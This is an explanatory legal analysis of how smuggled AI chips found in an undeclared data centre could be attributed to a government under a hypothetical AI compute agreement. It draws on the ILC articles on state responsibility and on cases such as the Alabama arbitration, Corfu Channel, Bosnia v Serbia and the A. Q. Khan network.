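# From a traced AI chip to state responsibility: how smuggled compute could be attributed to a government under an AI agreement

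## What does tracing a diverted chip prove, and what does it leave open?

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed for the arithmetic that trains and runs artificial intelligence models. It performs far more simple calculations at once than a laptop's main processor. The H100, from the American company Nvidia, can do about 989 trillion calculations per second. Companies link thousands of such chips in data centres to train their most capable models. The United States restricts where these chips may go, but smugglers evade the restrictions.

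An international agreement on AI would face the same problem. If states promised to limit or declare their chips, some chips would still end up in places that no government had declared. Diversion is the movement of an item away from its authorised user, place or use. Investigators can often work out the route a diverted chip took, but the route doesn't settle whether a government should be held responsible. Many of the people who handle a smuggled chip work for private firms, and the paperwork they leave is commercial.

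### Why an agreement would count chips

An agreement to limit AI needs something that inspectors can measure. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement methods, describes one common design. The parties set a compute threshold, the amount of computing power above which a violation becomes possible, and then list the types of chip to be tracked. The survey covers only AI accelerators and leaves to later research whether consumer graphics cards and general-purpose processors could also be used for a violation.

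*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains the fullest text available for testing how a state might answer for smuggled chips. It is a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban AI training above a set scale and bring nearly all AI chips into declared facilities, overseen by a monitoring body called the Coalition Technical Body. The paper presents the draft as an illustration, describes its numbers as guesses and says that the political will for it does not yet exist.

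Scher and colleagues would rather limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can predict with confidence what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so they limit computing power as a substitute. Chips are practical to count because they are expensive and specialised, and because frontier development takes thousands of them. Since chips differ in speed, the draft converts them into one unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the computing capacity of one H100.

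Any linked or co-located set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be kept in a declared facility and listed, with the chips' locations and identifiers, in the state's declared register of AI chips. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect very few individuals. On fairly optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations, above which the draft requires approval for a training run, and about two years to perform 10²⁴, above which it prohibits training.

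### What a completed trace contains

A trace reconstructs an item's path from its maker to the place where it was found, using serial numbers and sales, shipping and customs records. An AI chip can pass through several companies along the way. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some from server builders such as Dell, Lenovo and Super Micro, and some through distributors and resellers. The few major distributors rarely sell to end customers and instead supply resellers, many of them small firms scattered across the world.

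Each sale and shipment leaves documents: the contract and invoice, the export licence, the air waybill or bill of lading that travels with the cargo, the carrier's tracking data, and the warehouse's receiving report. An investigator with the serial number of a discovered chip can follow these records until they stop, which identifies the last company known to have held the chip.

Suppose States A, B and C have all joined an agreement with the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents for unmonitored clusters. A supplier in State A sells 2,048 H100-class chips, mounted eight to a server, to a declared buyer in State B. Months later, inspectors find the chips running in an undeclared data centre in State C.

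| Link in the chain | Typical records | What they establish in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Production and sales records with serial numbers | The chips are genuine and went to a named server builder |
| Exporter | Export licence, invoice, customs filing | 256 servers left State A lawfully for State B |
| Distributor and reseller | Purchase orders, contracts, warehouse logs | Each change of owner on the way to the buyer |
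| Last known holder | Receiving report, entry in State B's register | The declared buyer took delivery |
| Place of discovery | Serial numbers that inspectors read off the machines | The same chips are now in State C, in no register |

At 2,048 chips, the cluster is 128 times the draft's limit of 16. If 16 chips would take two years to reach the prohibited level of training, 2,048 would take less than six days. They would cost about $64 million at the 2025 price, which private investors could afford, so the cost alone does not suggest that a government was involved.

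It is also uncertain whether anyone would find the chips. Scher and colleagues consider data centres with 100,000 chips easy to locate and those with 10,000 "likely also relatively easy". They call it unclear how easy it would be to locate data centres with 1,000 chips, and expect that locating those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. A cluster of 2,048 chips falls in the uncertain range, and finding it might well depend on a whistleblower or a lucky inspection.

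Once inspectors have found the chips, the trace proves that they were diverted. The records place them at their authorised destination in State B, so the diversion happened between the last record there and the discovery in State C. Somebody moved 256 servers across a border in that interval, but the trace contains no documents covering it. The trace does supply a list of people to question about the move, starting with the buyer.

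Even the documented part may be false. Avellar and Grunewald rate checks on export documents as low in effectiveness, because people forge papers and hide behind obscure corporate structures. They expect such checks, used alone, to work only against evaders of low to moderate sophistication, and a government's covert procurement service is probably more sophisticated than that. Physical labels can also mislead. In a 2026 US indictment, prosecutors allege that smugglers put serial-number stickers on dummy servers to stand in for machines already shipped to China.

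Avellar and Grunewald think it may be impractical to follow chips through foreign companies without formal cooperation between governments, because investigators would need access to company books and possibly inspections abroad. In the example, the investigators need State B's help to learn what happened after delivery, and State B may have reasons to withhold it. Technical location checks would not solve this problem either. One method estimates where a chip is from how long it takes to respond to a trusted server, but it reveals little about chips that are in transit or in a warehouse and have not yet been installed.

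### Five explanations for the same trace

Suppose that every document in the example is authentic. The trace then fits at least five accounts of what State C did:

1. State C bought the chips. A ministry or a military institute placed the order through a shell company, and the data centre is a government facility under a private name.
2. State C directed the buyer. A private firm paid for the servers and owns them, but officials told it to get them.
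3. State C knowingly tolerated the trade. Nobody in government ordered anything. Officials knew that the servers were coming in and let them pass, perhaps because the country wanted the computing power.
4. State C was careless. No official knew, but ordinary checks on an importer with no trading history, or on a new building with a very large electricity contract, would have exposed the scheme.
5. State C was the victim of deception despite reasonable effort. Customs officers inspected the cargo and the ministry demanded declarations, and the smugglers beat both with forged papers.

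All five leave the same serial numbers, invoices and hall full of machines. They differ in what officials knew, what they ordered and what they did about it, which commercial records seldom cover. That evidence has to come from payment orders, intercepted messages, testimony, or the government's behaviour after somebody warned it.

The accounts can also overlap. If a customs officer takes a bribe to let the servers through, an official knew about the smuggling, but his government may not have known and may have been trying to stop it.

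State B needs the same scrutiny. Its declared buyer might have been a front for State B's own intelligence service, or an honest-looking company that lied to a diligent regulator. With five possibilities for each state, a single trace is compatible with 25 combinations. Some are far-fetched, but the trace alone does not eliminate them. It therefore does not show that the state where the chips turned up is at fault, or that it is the only one at fault.

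### A state can only breach a duty that it owes

Under the law of state responsibility, a state commits an international wrong when conduct attributable to it breaches a duty it owed. Attribution is the legal step of treating a person's or group's conduct as the state's own. If State C bought the chips or directed the buyer, the smuggling itself may count as the state's act. If State C tolerated the trade or was careless, the smuggling normally remains a private act, and any wrong by the state lies in failing to prevent it. Lawyers judge that failure by the standard of due diligence, a duty to make the efforts reasonably expected of a state. A government that made those efforts but was deceived has met this duty, though it would still have breached an obligation of result, which requires a stated outcome however hard the state tried.

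United Nations panels of experts have the most practice at linking traced goods to governments. These small, independent groups are appointed to investigate and report on compliance with Security Council sanctions, and several have had to decide how much a traced weapon or component shows about a state's involvement.

Those panels can cite a Security Council resolution that binds the states they investigate. No equivalent exists for AI chips, and smugglers who ship controlled chips to China without the required licence are today breaking US law. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A January 2026 rule made some of them, including Nvidia's H200, eligible for case-by-case licensing, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported new restrictions in November.

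In *Rationed Intelligence* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), Shivam Kumar explains that the bureau claims authority under that law even over chips made in foreign factories, because advanced chipmaking everywhere depends at some stage on American technology. Kumar says foreign firms comply because exclusion from the American market could destroy them, not because international law obliges them to.

The export rules are US domestic law, so they impose no international duty on China, including any duty to enforce them. Members of a smuggling ring who bring H100s into China commit an offence under US law, but the Chinese government would not breach a duty owed to the United States merely by knowing about it. A trace alone is not enough to hold the sellers liable either. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia and the server builders are liable for what happens after a resale only if they had "knowledge"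 that the reseller intended a diversion, though warning signs oblige them to inquire.

An agreement would give each party a duty to the others concerning the chips on its territory. Under the draft, State C would have to ensure that every cluster above the limit was in a declared facility, and the 2,048 chips would be evidence that it had not done so. Finding the same chips in a state that never joined would not show a breach, because that state would have no duties under the agreement.

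As of early December 2026, states have concluded no binding agreement of this kind since the draft appeared. On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organisation. China describes the organisation's purpose as promoting cooperation and global governance (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026), which falls well short of requiring states to declare chips. In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, but their summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

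The US and Chinese leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an understanding on basic AI safety. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported the US Treasury Secretary's statement after the meeting that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. They settled little on chips, and Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) listed AI chips and export controls among the big remaining disputes.

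The closest text to this subject is the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November, in which the United States and nine partners committed to coordinating the protection of AI supply chains. China is not a signatory. The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative. Bean acknowledges in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics have faulted the initiative for being non-binding. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), the declaration proposes five working groups but does not specify how the signatories will carry out their commitments.

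## When does a smuggler's act count as an act of the state?

Whether the smuggling of the 2,048 chips counts as State C's own act depends on the rules of attribution. The standard source for those rules is the articles on state responsibility by the International Law Commission (2007), a United Nations body of legal experts. The Commission adopted the articles in 2001, and the official text with commentaries appeared in 2007. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments use them because much of their content is customary law, which binds states through their accepted practice without requiring a signature.

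International law does not hold a state responsible for the conduct of people or companies merely because they are linked to it by nationality, residence or incorporation. The International Law Commission explains that this is partly to respect the autonomy of people who act on their own account. A smuggler's nationality or his company's place of registration therefore does little to prove that a state is responsible. The Commission quotes a claims tribunal's view that an accuser must identify "with reasonable certainty the actors and their association with the State".

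### Ministries, provinces and outsourced inspectors

Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ is the conduct of the state. Organs include ministries, courts, armies and police forces, and officials of any rank count. If a military research institute in State C orders the 256 servers, State C has ordered them. According to the International Law Commission, this holds even if the transaction is commercial. A government cannot avoid attribution by giving the institute a separate legal personality, or by denying in its own law that a body is an organ when it in fact acts as one.

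The same rule covers regional and local government. If a province built the undeclared data centre to attract industry, and the national government learned of it only from the inspectors, building it would still be State C's act. In the Pellat case of 1929, a French-Mexican claims commission held that a federal state is responsible for the acts of its component states even where the constitution gives the central government no control over them. A state that signs an AI agreement therefore risks breaching it through the acts of any provincial authority with money to spend on computing.

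Article 5 extends attribution to bodies outside the state's structure that exercise governmental authority under its law. The International Law Commission gives the example of a railway company with police powers. The company's use of those powers counts as an act of the state, but its ticket sales and purchases of rolling stock do not. State C might likewise appoint a private firm to inspect data centres and enter their chips in the national register. If the firm made a false entry, that would count as an act of State C. If the firm also smuggled in chips for a data centre of its own, Article 5 would not attribute the smuggling to State C.

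### Officials who disobey, and officials who take bribes

Under Article 7, a state is responsible for what an official does in an official capacity, even if he exceeds his authority or breaks his instructions. This rules out a defence that governments will often raise, that the official had no permission. Spain's government justified such a rule in 1898 on the practical ground that in most cases nobody could prove whether an agent had acted on orders.

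In the Caire case, the leading example, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French national, failed, took him to a barracks and shot him. Mexico was responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their status and used means that their position gave them. By the same reasoning, State C would be responsible if a colonel ordered smuggled chips against written policy, signed as director of the army's computing centre and sent army trucks to collect them. It would not be responsible under Article 7 if he invested his own savings in a cousin's smuggling business.

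Bribery is a harder case. Suppose a customs officer takes $20,000 to clear the 256 servers without inspection. In a footnote, the International Law Commission treats accepting a bribe to perform an official act as unauthorised conduct that Article 7 covers, but it declines to work through the situations that could follow. The officer's clearance is an official act, so it is legally an act of State C. However, he did not buy, ship or install the chips, and the bribe he took does not make those acts attributable to the state.

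How much the clearance matters then depends on the agreement's wording. If State C has promised to inspect every import of AI chips, the corrupt clearance breaches that promise immediately. If its only duty concerns clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, the clearance is one step towards a breach that others completed, and the case against State C probably has to rest on its failure to stop them.

It may also be unclear whether the officer acted in an official capacity. In the Mallén case, a US-Mexican commission separated two acts by the same official, one private and the other official though abusive, and attributed only the official one to the state. A customs officer who stamps a false form is using the power of his office. A tribunal could reasonably decide either way if he instead told smugglers over dinner which shift is lax, because he would be using only what he learned on the job.

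Some lawyers would restrict attribution further. In disputes between foreign investors and governments, they argue that a state should seldom answer for an official who takes bribes, because no investor can reasonably believe he has authority to take them. That argument carries less weight between parties to an AI agreement, because State A never dealt with the officer or relied on his authority. The International Law Commission similarly says that a state whose official took a bribe could hardly be responsible to the state that paid it, but might well be responsible to a third state. The paying state would be responsible too, so investigators would have a case against State B if its intelligence service had bribed the officer.

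### Private agents and state-owned companies

Most smugglers hold no government office, so investigators will usually turn to Article 8. It covers private people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the conduct that broke the rule. If State C's defence ministry tells a broker to smuggle in 2,048 H100s and he does, the smuggling is State C's act.

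A ministry might instead tell the broker to buy the chips lawfully, but he smuggles them because that is quicker. The International Law Commission holds that a state that gives lawful instructions to an outsider does not generally assume the risk that he will carry them out unlawfully. It asks whether the unlawful act was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. The ICTY (1999), the UN tribunal that tried crimes from the Yugoslav wars, took a stricter view in its appeal judgment against Duško Tadić. The judges imagined a state hiring a private detective to protect a foreign diplomat, and the detective mistreating the diplomat. They thought the state should answer for the detective much as it answers for a disobedient official. Even under the Commission's approach, a ministry that demanded chips faster than any licensed seller could deliver them would struggle to rely on its lawful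 instructions, since it would have good reason to expect smuggling.

International law generally treats a company as separate from its owners, and the International Law Commission applies that to governments as well as private shareholders. If a national telecoms company owns the data centre in State C, the company register proves the ownership, but ownership alone is generally not enough to make the company's conduct an act of the state. The Commission cites a case in which a state-owned Iranian oil company took over property. The seizure did not count as Iran's conduct because nobody had proved that the state used its ownership to direct it.

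Tribunals have attributed a company's conduct to the state where the company exercised public powers, or where the state used its ownership specifically to achieve a particular result. A board minute recording a minister's demand for the servers would therefore be much stronger evidence for attributing the conduct to State C than a 100 per cent shareholding. The company's legal separation from the state also fails where the company is a mere device for fraud or evasion. A shell company that a ministry set up last year, with no staff and no business except buying these servers, may fit that description, but a telecoms company with 40,000 employees and its own commercial reasons for wanting AI chips probably does not.

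### How much control is enough?

The main dispute over Article 8 concerns groups that depend on a state's support but make many of their own decisions. It goes back to the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). The Court had to decide whether the United States was responsible for atrocities by the contras, rebels whom it had financed, trained and equipped to fight Nicaragua's government. The Court required proof that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the contras committed the alleged violations. Neither heavy subsidies nor general control over a highly dependent force was enough.

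The Court did attribute acts such as the mining of Nicaraguan ports to the United States when a smaller group of Latin American operatives carried them out. American officials had paid these operatives, given them specific instructions and supervised them in those acts.

In Tadić, the ICTY held that effective control is not the test in every case. It had to decide whether the Bosnian Serb army was acting for Yugoslavia, because the answer determined whether the war was international and which war crimes rules applied. For an organised armed group, the judges required only "overall control". This means the state must help coordinate or plan the group's general military activity, as well as pay and equip it, but need not order the particular act. The judges reasoned that members of such a group follow its chain of command, and that a stricter test would let governments disclaim responsibility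 by giving no specific instructions.

They also relied on earlier decisions, including the Yeager case, in which the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal held Iran responsible for revolutionary guards who forced Americans out of the country. The tribunal did not ask whether anyone had specifically ordered those expulsions.

The International Law Commission played down the conflict, noting that the Yugoslavia tribunal dealt with the guilt of individuals, not the responsibility of states. The tribunal had already answered that objection by arguing that whether someone acted for a state is a preliminary question, which logically must have the same answer in both kinds of case.

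The International Court of Justice (2007) nevertheless kept the effective control test when Bosnia sued Serbia over genocide. By thirteen votes to two, it found that Serbia had not committed genocide, either through its own organs or through others for whose acts it was responsible. It also found that Serbia had breached its separate duty to prevent genocide. SENSE Centar, a documentation centre on the Yugoslavia tribunal, argues that Serbia would have been guilty of complicity in the Srebrenica genocide if the Court had accepted the tribunal's finding that Belgrade had overall control of the Bosnian Serb army.

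The Court's test has an obvious weakness. As Eatwell, in *State Responsibility for the Unlawful Conduct of Armed Groups*, argues, states that sponsor terrorism or international crimes can avoid direct responsibility by keeping their proxies at arm's length. A government that wanted smuggled chips could do the same. The answers would vary with what State C's industry ministry did for a ring of traders:

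| What the ministry did | Effective control | Overall control, if it applies to smugglers |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the ring an annual grant | Smuggling not attributable | Smuggling not attributable |
| Gave the grant and helped plan the year's purchases and routes | Not attributable without control of the operation that brought in these chips | Attributable |
| Directed the operation that brought in the 2,048 chips | Attributable | Attributable |

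The two tests give different results only in the middle row, and the looser one, overall control, may not apply to smugglers at all. In most of its reasoning, the ICTY reserved that test for military or paramilitary groups and required specific instructions or later public approval for everyone else. One later passage extends the test to "any other hierarchically organised group", which might include a ring with a boss, salaried couriers and a set division of labour, but not a loose chain of resellers who have never met. The judges also required more extensive and compelling proof of control where a group acts outside the sponsoring state's territory, as a chip-smuggling ring usually would.

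A monitoring body would be unwise to build a case on overall control, since the court most likely to hear a dispute between states has rejected that test. The stricter test may be easier to meet for chip smuggling than it was for the contras' acts. An armed group can choose its own targets for years on a general subsidy, but a smuggler filling an order needs to know which chips the customer wants, how many and where to deliver them. If a ministry orders 2,048 chips from a supplier that it knows will smuggle them, the order comes close to being an instruction. The harder cases are standing subsidies, guaranteed purchase prices and officials who signal that they will ask no questions.

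### Approval afterwards, and help to another state

Under Article 11, a state also becomes responsible for private conduct that it acknowledges and adopts as its own. The International Law Commission illustrates this with the militants who seized the United States embassy in Tehran in November 1979. The evidence did not show that they had acted for Iran when they stormed the building. Ayatollah Khomeini and other Iranian authorities then endorsed the occupation and decided to prolong it, and from that point the detention of the hostages was an act of Iran.

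A state does not adopt private conduct as its own merely by approving of it. If inspectors report the hidden data centre and a minister praises its owners, State C has not adopted their conduct. But if the government transfers the machines to a state institute and keeps them running undeclared, it has probably adopted the data centre's operation as its own. Adoption must be clear and unequivocal, but a government can show it through conduct as well as words. Adoption can also be partial, so State C might become responsible for operating the data centre but not for the smuggling that supplied it.

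Article 16 is the relevant rule for State B, where the trail of documents ended. A state is responsible for aiding another state's wrong if it knows the circumstances, intends its help to facilitate the wrong, and would itself break the law by doing the same thing. The help must contribute significantly to the wrong, but it need not be essential. The International Law Commission mentions helping another state to evade Security Council sanctions as a possible case. If officials in State B knowingly issued false transit papers so that State C's defence ministry could stock an undeclared data centre, State B would probably meet all the conditions.

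Article 16 has two limits that matter for chips. It covers only help given to a state that commits a wrong, so State B is not responsible under it if the smuggling into State C was purely private and State C committed no wrong. It also does not apply to a supplier or transit country that stayed outside the agreement.

Private sales of other technologies raise the same difficulty. CCDCOE's *Scenario 11*, a legal exercise from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, concerns surveillance tools sold in defiance of international sanctions. State A's organs take no direct part in the sale, so an accuser cannot treat it as an organ's act. The accuser needs to show either another ground for attributing the sale to State A or a failure by State A itself.

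### The A. Q. Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan's nuclear network shows how far these rules apply when the suspected smuggler runs a state laboratory. Khan, a metallurgist who had worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s, built a covert purchasing network for Pakistan's gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. He also headed the laboratory that produced the enriched uranium. The network later began to sell too. According to *The collective complicity for AQ Khan* (Jaishankar, 2021), Khan transferred sensitive nuclear technology to Iran, Libya, North Korea and others between the 1980s and 2003.

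Pakistan denied authorising the sales. In February 2004, Khan confessed on television and said the government had never approved the sales. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day, and in May 2006 the Foreign Office declared the matter closed. Khan later withdrew his confession.

Article 4 makes the purchases fairly easy to attribute to Pakistan. The laboratory was a state body, so its purchases of components for Pakistan's own programme were acts of the state, even when front companies handled the paperwork. For the sales, Article 4 establishes only that Khan held a post in a state body, which leaves open whether he sold in that capacity.

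Pakistan could be responsible for Khan's sales despite its denial, because under Article 7 a state is responsible for officials who act without permission. It also would not matter if Khan sold for profit, since the International Law Commission treats improper motives as irrelevant when an official acts with apparent authority. The case for attribution is strongest for equipment and designs from the laboratory itself, which he could supply only because of his position. This resembles the Caire case, in which the officers used means that came with their rank.

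The case is weaker for components made by private workshops abroad and shipped by foreign middlemen, especially after Khan lost the directorship in 2001. A tribunal might well divide his dealings as the commission in Mallén divided the official's acts, attributing some transfers to Pakistan and treating others as private business. The length of the trade would also count against Pakistan because, as the International Law Commission notes, a state may be at fault for systematic or recurrent misconduct that it knew or ought to have known about and should have stopped.

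To attribute the foreign middlemen's own acts to Pakistan, an accuser would have to rely on Article 8, and the public evidence for that is thinner. *Pakistan's Nuclear Programme and the AQ Khan Proliferation Network*, an Indian account, describes the network as having "occasional albeit tacit approval of the State". Even if that is right, tacit approval falls short of an instruction, and occasional approval could show effective control over particular transfers only if it were tied to them. An Indian source also has reasons to read the evidence against Pakistan. It is still disputed who in the army and government knew of which sales, and whether anyone ordered them. After Khan's death in 2021, Jaishankar wrote that many such questions remained unanswered, and that this suited those in Pakistan and elsewhere who had enabled Khan.

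Even if a tribunal had found that Khan sold centrifuges as an organ of Pakistan, it could have had difficulty naming a duty that Pakistan had breached. Pakistan had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Security Council did not require all states to control such exports until April 2004, after the network had collapsed. Iran and Libya had joined the treaty, but Article 16 would not make Pakistan responsible for helping them break obligations that it did not share.

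## When is a state responsible for failing to stop private smuggling?

An accuser who can't show that State C bought the 2,048 chips or directed the people who did can still argue that State C should have stopped them. The wrong is then the inaction of State C's own officials. The accuser has to show that State C had a duty to prevent the smuggling and made less effort than that duty required. Since 1872, tribunals have been working out how much effort is enough.

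### The warships from Liverpool

During the American Civil War, private British shipyards built cruisers for the Confederacy, the breakaway southern states. The cruisers hunted American merchant ships, and the *Alabama* alone reportedly captured and destroyed 70 of them. Britain was officially neutral, and the American claim against it did not depend on showing that the British government had ordered the ships.

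In the 1871 Treaty of Washington, the two governments referred the dispute to five arbitrators and gave them three rules to apply. A neutral government had to use due diligence to stop anyone in its jurisdiction from equipping a vessel that it had "reasonable ground to believe" was meant for war against a friendly power, and to stop such a vessel from leaving. It could not let either side use its ports as a naval base or to obtain arms or recruits. It also had to use due diligence to prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from breaching these duties. British counsel, in an argument that The Gazette printed, stressed that none of the rules obliged a neutral to prevent such acts in all circumstances. The outcome therefore depended on what Britain had known and done.

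On 23 June 1862, according to the letters in the U.S. Department of State's *Statement of facts relative to the Alabama*, the American minister in London warned the British Foreign Secretary that a Confederate warship near Liverpool was almost ready. He enclosed a report from Thomas Dudley, the American consul in Liverpool, that a foreman at the yard had described the ship as a privateer for the southern government. A week later, the British government's lawyers advised that, if the report was true, the ship clearly violated British law and officials ought to prevent her from sailing.

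Customs officers had free access to the yard. The builders did not hide that she was a warship, but they would not discuss her destination. The customs commissioners decided that they lacked grounds to detain her and invited Dudley to supply evidence. On 9 July he sent a letter naming the Confederate officer who was to command her and the firm that had advanced the money. The local collector of customs replied the next day that he did not think his officers could act on it. The ship left on 29 July, 36 days after the minister's warning, and took on her equipment near the Azores from two other vessels sent from Britain.

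The tribunal in *The Geneva Award in the "Alabama" Claims* (1872) held that Britain had failed to use due diligence over the *Alabama*. The government had ignored repeated warnings and ordered the ship's detention too late for the order to be carried out. It later let the ship into colonial ports when it should have seized her. The tribunal also rejected weak domestic law as an excuse. All five arbitrators found against Britain over the *Alabama*, including the British arbitrator, who gave separate reasons and would not sign the award. By four votes to one, they ordered Britain to pay $15.5 million in gold for all the claims.

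The same arbitrators did not hold Britain liable for a ship merely because it came from Britain. They found Britain not liable at all for the *Georgia* and four other ships. The *Shenandoah* had left London as a merchant vessel called the *Sea King* and became a cruiser only near Madeira, and the arbitrators unanimously found no lack of diligence up to that point. By three votes to two, they held Britain liable for her later acts because the authorities in Melbourne had negligently let her recruit men there.

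The customs officers who inspected the *Alabama* could see that she was a warship, but an official in State C who opens a crate of AI servers learns little about their purpose unless he knows who ordered them. The same server models go to universities and to smugglers. A case over chips will therefore usually depend on context and warnings, much as the *Sea King* case would have if someone had warned the British government about her.

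### What the government knew

On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters. The explosions killed 45 sailors and wounded 42, according to the International Court of Justice's summary of the *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949). Britain argued that two Yugoslav warships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance, and it produced a witness who had seen mines being loaded at a Yugoslav port. It made little attempt to prove that Albania, which had no navy, had laid them itself.

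In *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), the International Court of Justice found this evidence too weak for such a serious charge and concluded that the minelayers remained unknown. It still held Albania responsible, by eleven votes to five, because Albania must have known about the minefield and warned nobody, although lookouts had reported the British ships almost two hours before the first explosion.

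The International Court of Justice's reasoning on knowledge applies closely to an undeclared data centre. A state's control over its territory does not by itself prove that it knew, or ought to have known, what somebody did there, nor does it shift the burden of proof. But the state may have to give an explanation, and pleading ignorance is not enough. Because that state also controls access to the evidence, the Court allowed the injured state "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact", provided they left no room for reasonable doubt.

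Two groups of facts convinced the judges. The first concerned Albania's behaviour. Albania had guarded the channel so closely that it fired towards British cruisers in May 1946. Once it knew of the minefield, it protested strongly about the British ships that had come to sweep it, but not about whoever had laid it. It also held no investigation, whereas Greece appointed a commission of inquiry.

The other group of facts concerned what a lookout could detect. The minelayers must have spent at least two hours close to the coast, with the nearest mine only 500 metres from shore. The Court's experts tested this at the site by having a boat without lights sail past an observation point on a moonless night. Observers heard the engine at 1,800 metres and first saw the boat at 570 metres.

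A monitoring body could investigate State C in a similar way. It would look at how officials behaved, for example whether they questioned the owners of the hidden data centre or only complained about the inspectors. It could also assess how likely officials were to have missed the site. At roughly 10 kilowatts each, the 256 servers would draw about 2.6 megawatts before cooling, so investigators could find out which offices must approve a connection of that size and what the applicant told them. But such a load is unremarkable in a large industrial economy, so the inference that officials knew would be much weaker than it was for a minefield under a guarded cliff.

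The Corfu judgment concerned a state's duty not to "knowingly" allow its territory to be used against the rights of other states, and the judges found that Albania knew. Other duties require less knowledge. In the Bosnian genocide case, the International Court of Justice held that a state's duty to prevent genocide arises when it learns of a serious risk of genocide, or should normally have learned of it. Complicity requires that the state's organs were aware that genocide was under way or about to begin. The court did not find Serbia complicit because such awareness was not proved, but Serbia could hardly have been unaware of the risk.

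The judges also warned that they were not setting a rule for every treaty, because what a duty to prevent requires depends on the treaty's wording. An AI agreement that covered only smuggling a government "knowingly" tolerated would excuse officials who carelessly failed to check shipments, unless it added "or should have known."

### What the government could do

Serbia's responsibility also depended on its influence. The International Court of Justice held that a state must use "all means reasonably available" to it to prevent genocide, and that those means vary greatly with its distance from the events, its links to the people involved and its legal powers. Serbia had financed and equipped the Bosnian Serb army, which gave it more influence than any other party to the Genocide Convention. On 14 July 1995, during the killing at Srebrenica, the European Union's negotiator told President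 Slobodan Milošević of his serious concern. Serbia did not show the Court that it had taken any step to prevent the killing.

Serbia argued that it had been powerless. The Court held that a state breaches the duty if it had means that might have helped and manifestly did not use them, even if it can prove that they would have failed. It reasoned that several states acting together might succeed where one would not.

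Evidence that fails to establish attribution can therefore still help an accuser. Serbia's money and supplies proved that it had influence over the people who committed the massacre, though not that it controlled the massacre itself. Similarly, a minister's annual grant to a ring of chip traders would not make their smuggling an act of State C, but it would make it hard for him to claim that he had no way to pressure them.

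*Armed Activities*, a case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, shows how the duty changes with control. Ugandan soldiers and officers in eastern Congo looted and traded in natural resources. Uganda pointed to a December 1998 radio broadcast in which its president prohibited his forces from doing business there. The International Court of Justice (2005) drew on a Ugandan inquiry, the Porter Commission, which had found that General James Kazini knew of the trading and took no real action until the matter became public. The commission concluded that he had sent stern radio messages mainly "to cover himself".

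In *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo*, the International Court of Justice found that Uganda had breached its duty of vigilance over its own troops, but not over the rebel groups outside Ituri, a district that Uganda occupied. But inside Ituri, Uganda was responsible even for looting by private actors, as CEOBS explains in *Are cases over the exploitation of natural resources in the DRC helping*. As the occupying power, Uganda had taken on the task of keeping order there.

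Uganda counterclaimed that Zaire, as Congo was then called, had tolerated rebels on its territory who attacked Uganda. The Court rejected this claim for the period before May 1997. Because neither government could stop the rebels in the remote border country where they operated, the Court did not treat Zaire's inaction as toleration. Judge Pieter Kooijmans disagreed. He thought a state under a duty of vigilance should have to show what efforts it had made and what difficulties it had met, and he found no evidence of either from Zaire.

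His view suits chips better than the majority's does. Zaire's army would have had to fight in the mountains before it had any efforts to report. A customs service produces records in its ordinary work, so giving them to a monitoring body is a small burden. If State C has no inspection logs, no correspondence with the importer and no explanation for why they are missing, the monitoring body can infer more about its effort than the majority was willing to infer from Zaire's silence.

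These cases also differ in what the losing state had to pay. Bosnia received a declaration that Serbia had broken the law but no money, because the International Court of Justice could not be sure that Serbian efforts would have averted the genocide. For Ituri, the International Court of Justice (2022) reversed the burden of proof, requiring Uganda to show that its failure as an occupying power had not caused a particular injury. Ventura's *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* reports that the Court ordered Uganda to pay $325 million, which also covered the acts of its own soldiers. Under the approach taken to Serbia, State A might prove that State C was negligent and still receive only a declaration, because determined smugglers might have got the chips in anyway.

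### Why riskier activities demand more effort

The Alabama arbitrators said that a neutral must exercise diligence "in exact proportion to the risks" its failure would create for others. Two advisory opinions have since developed the idea. These opinions do not bind states as judgments do, but governments and courts give them considerable weight.

In February 2011, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea considered states' responsibility for private companies that mine the deep seabed. Each company needs a sponsoring state, which must "ensure" that the company follows the rules. The Chamber read this as a duty to make the best possible efforts, so a state that made those efforts would not be liable merely because its company broke the rules. It also held that riskier activities require a stricter standard, and that measures adequate today may become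 inadequate as knowledge improves.

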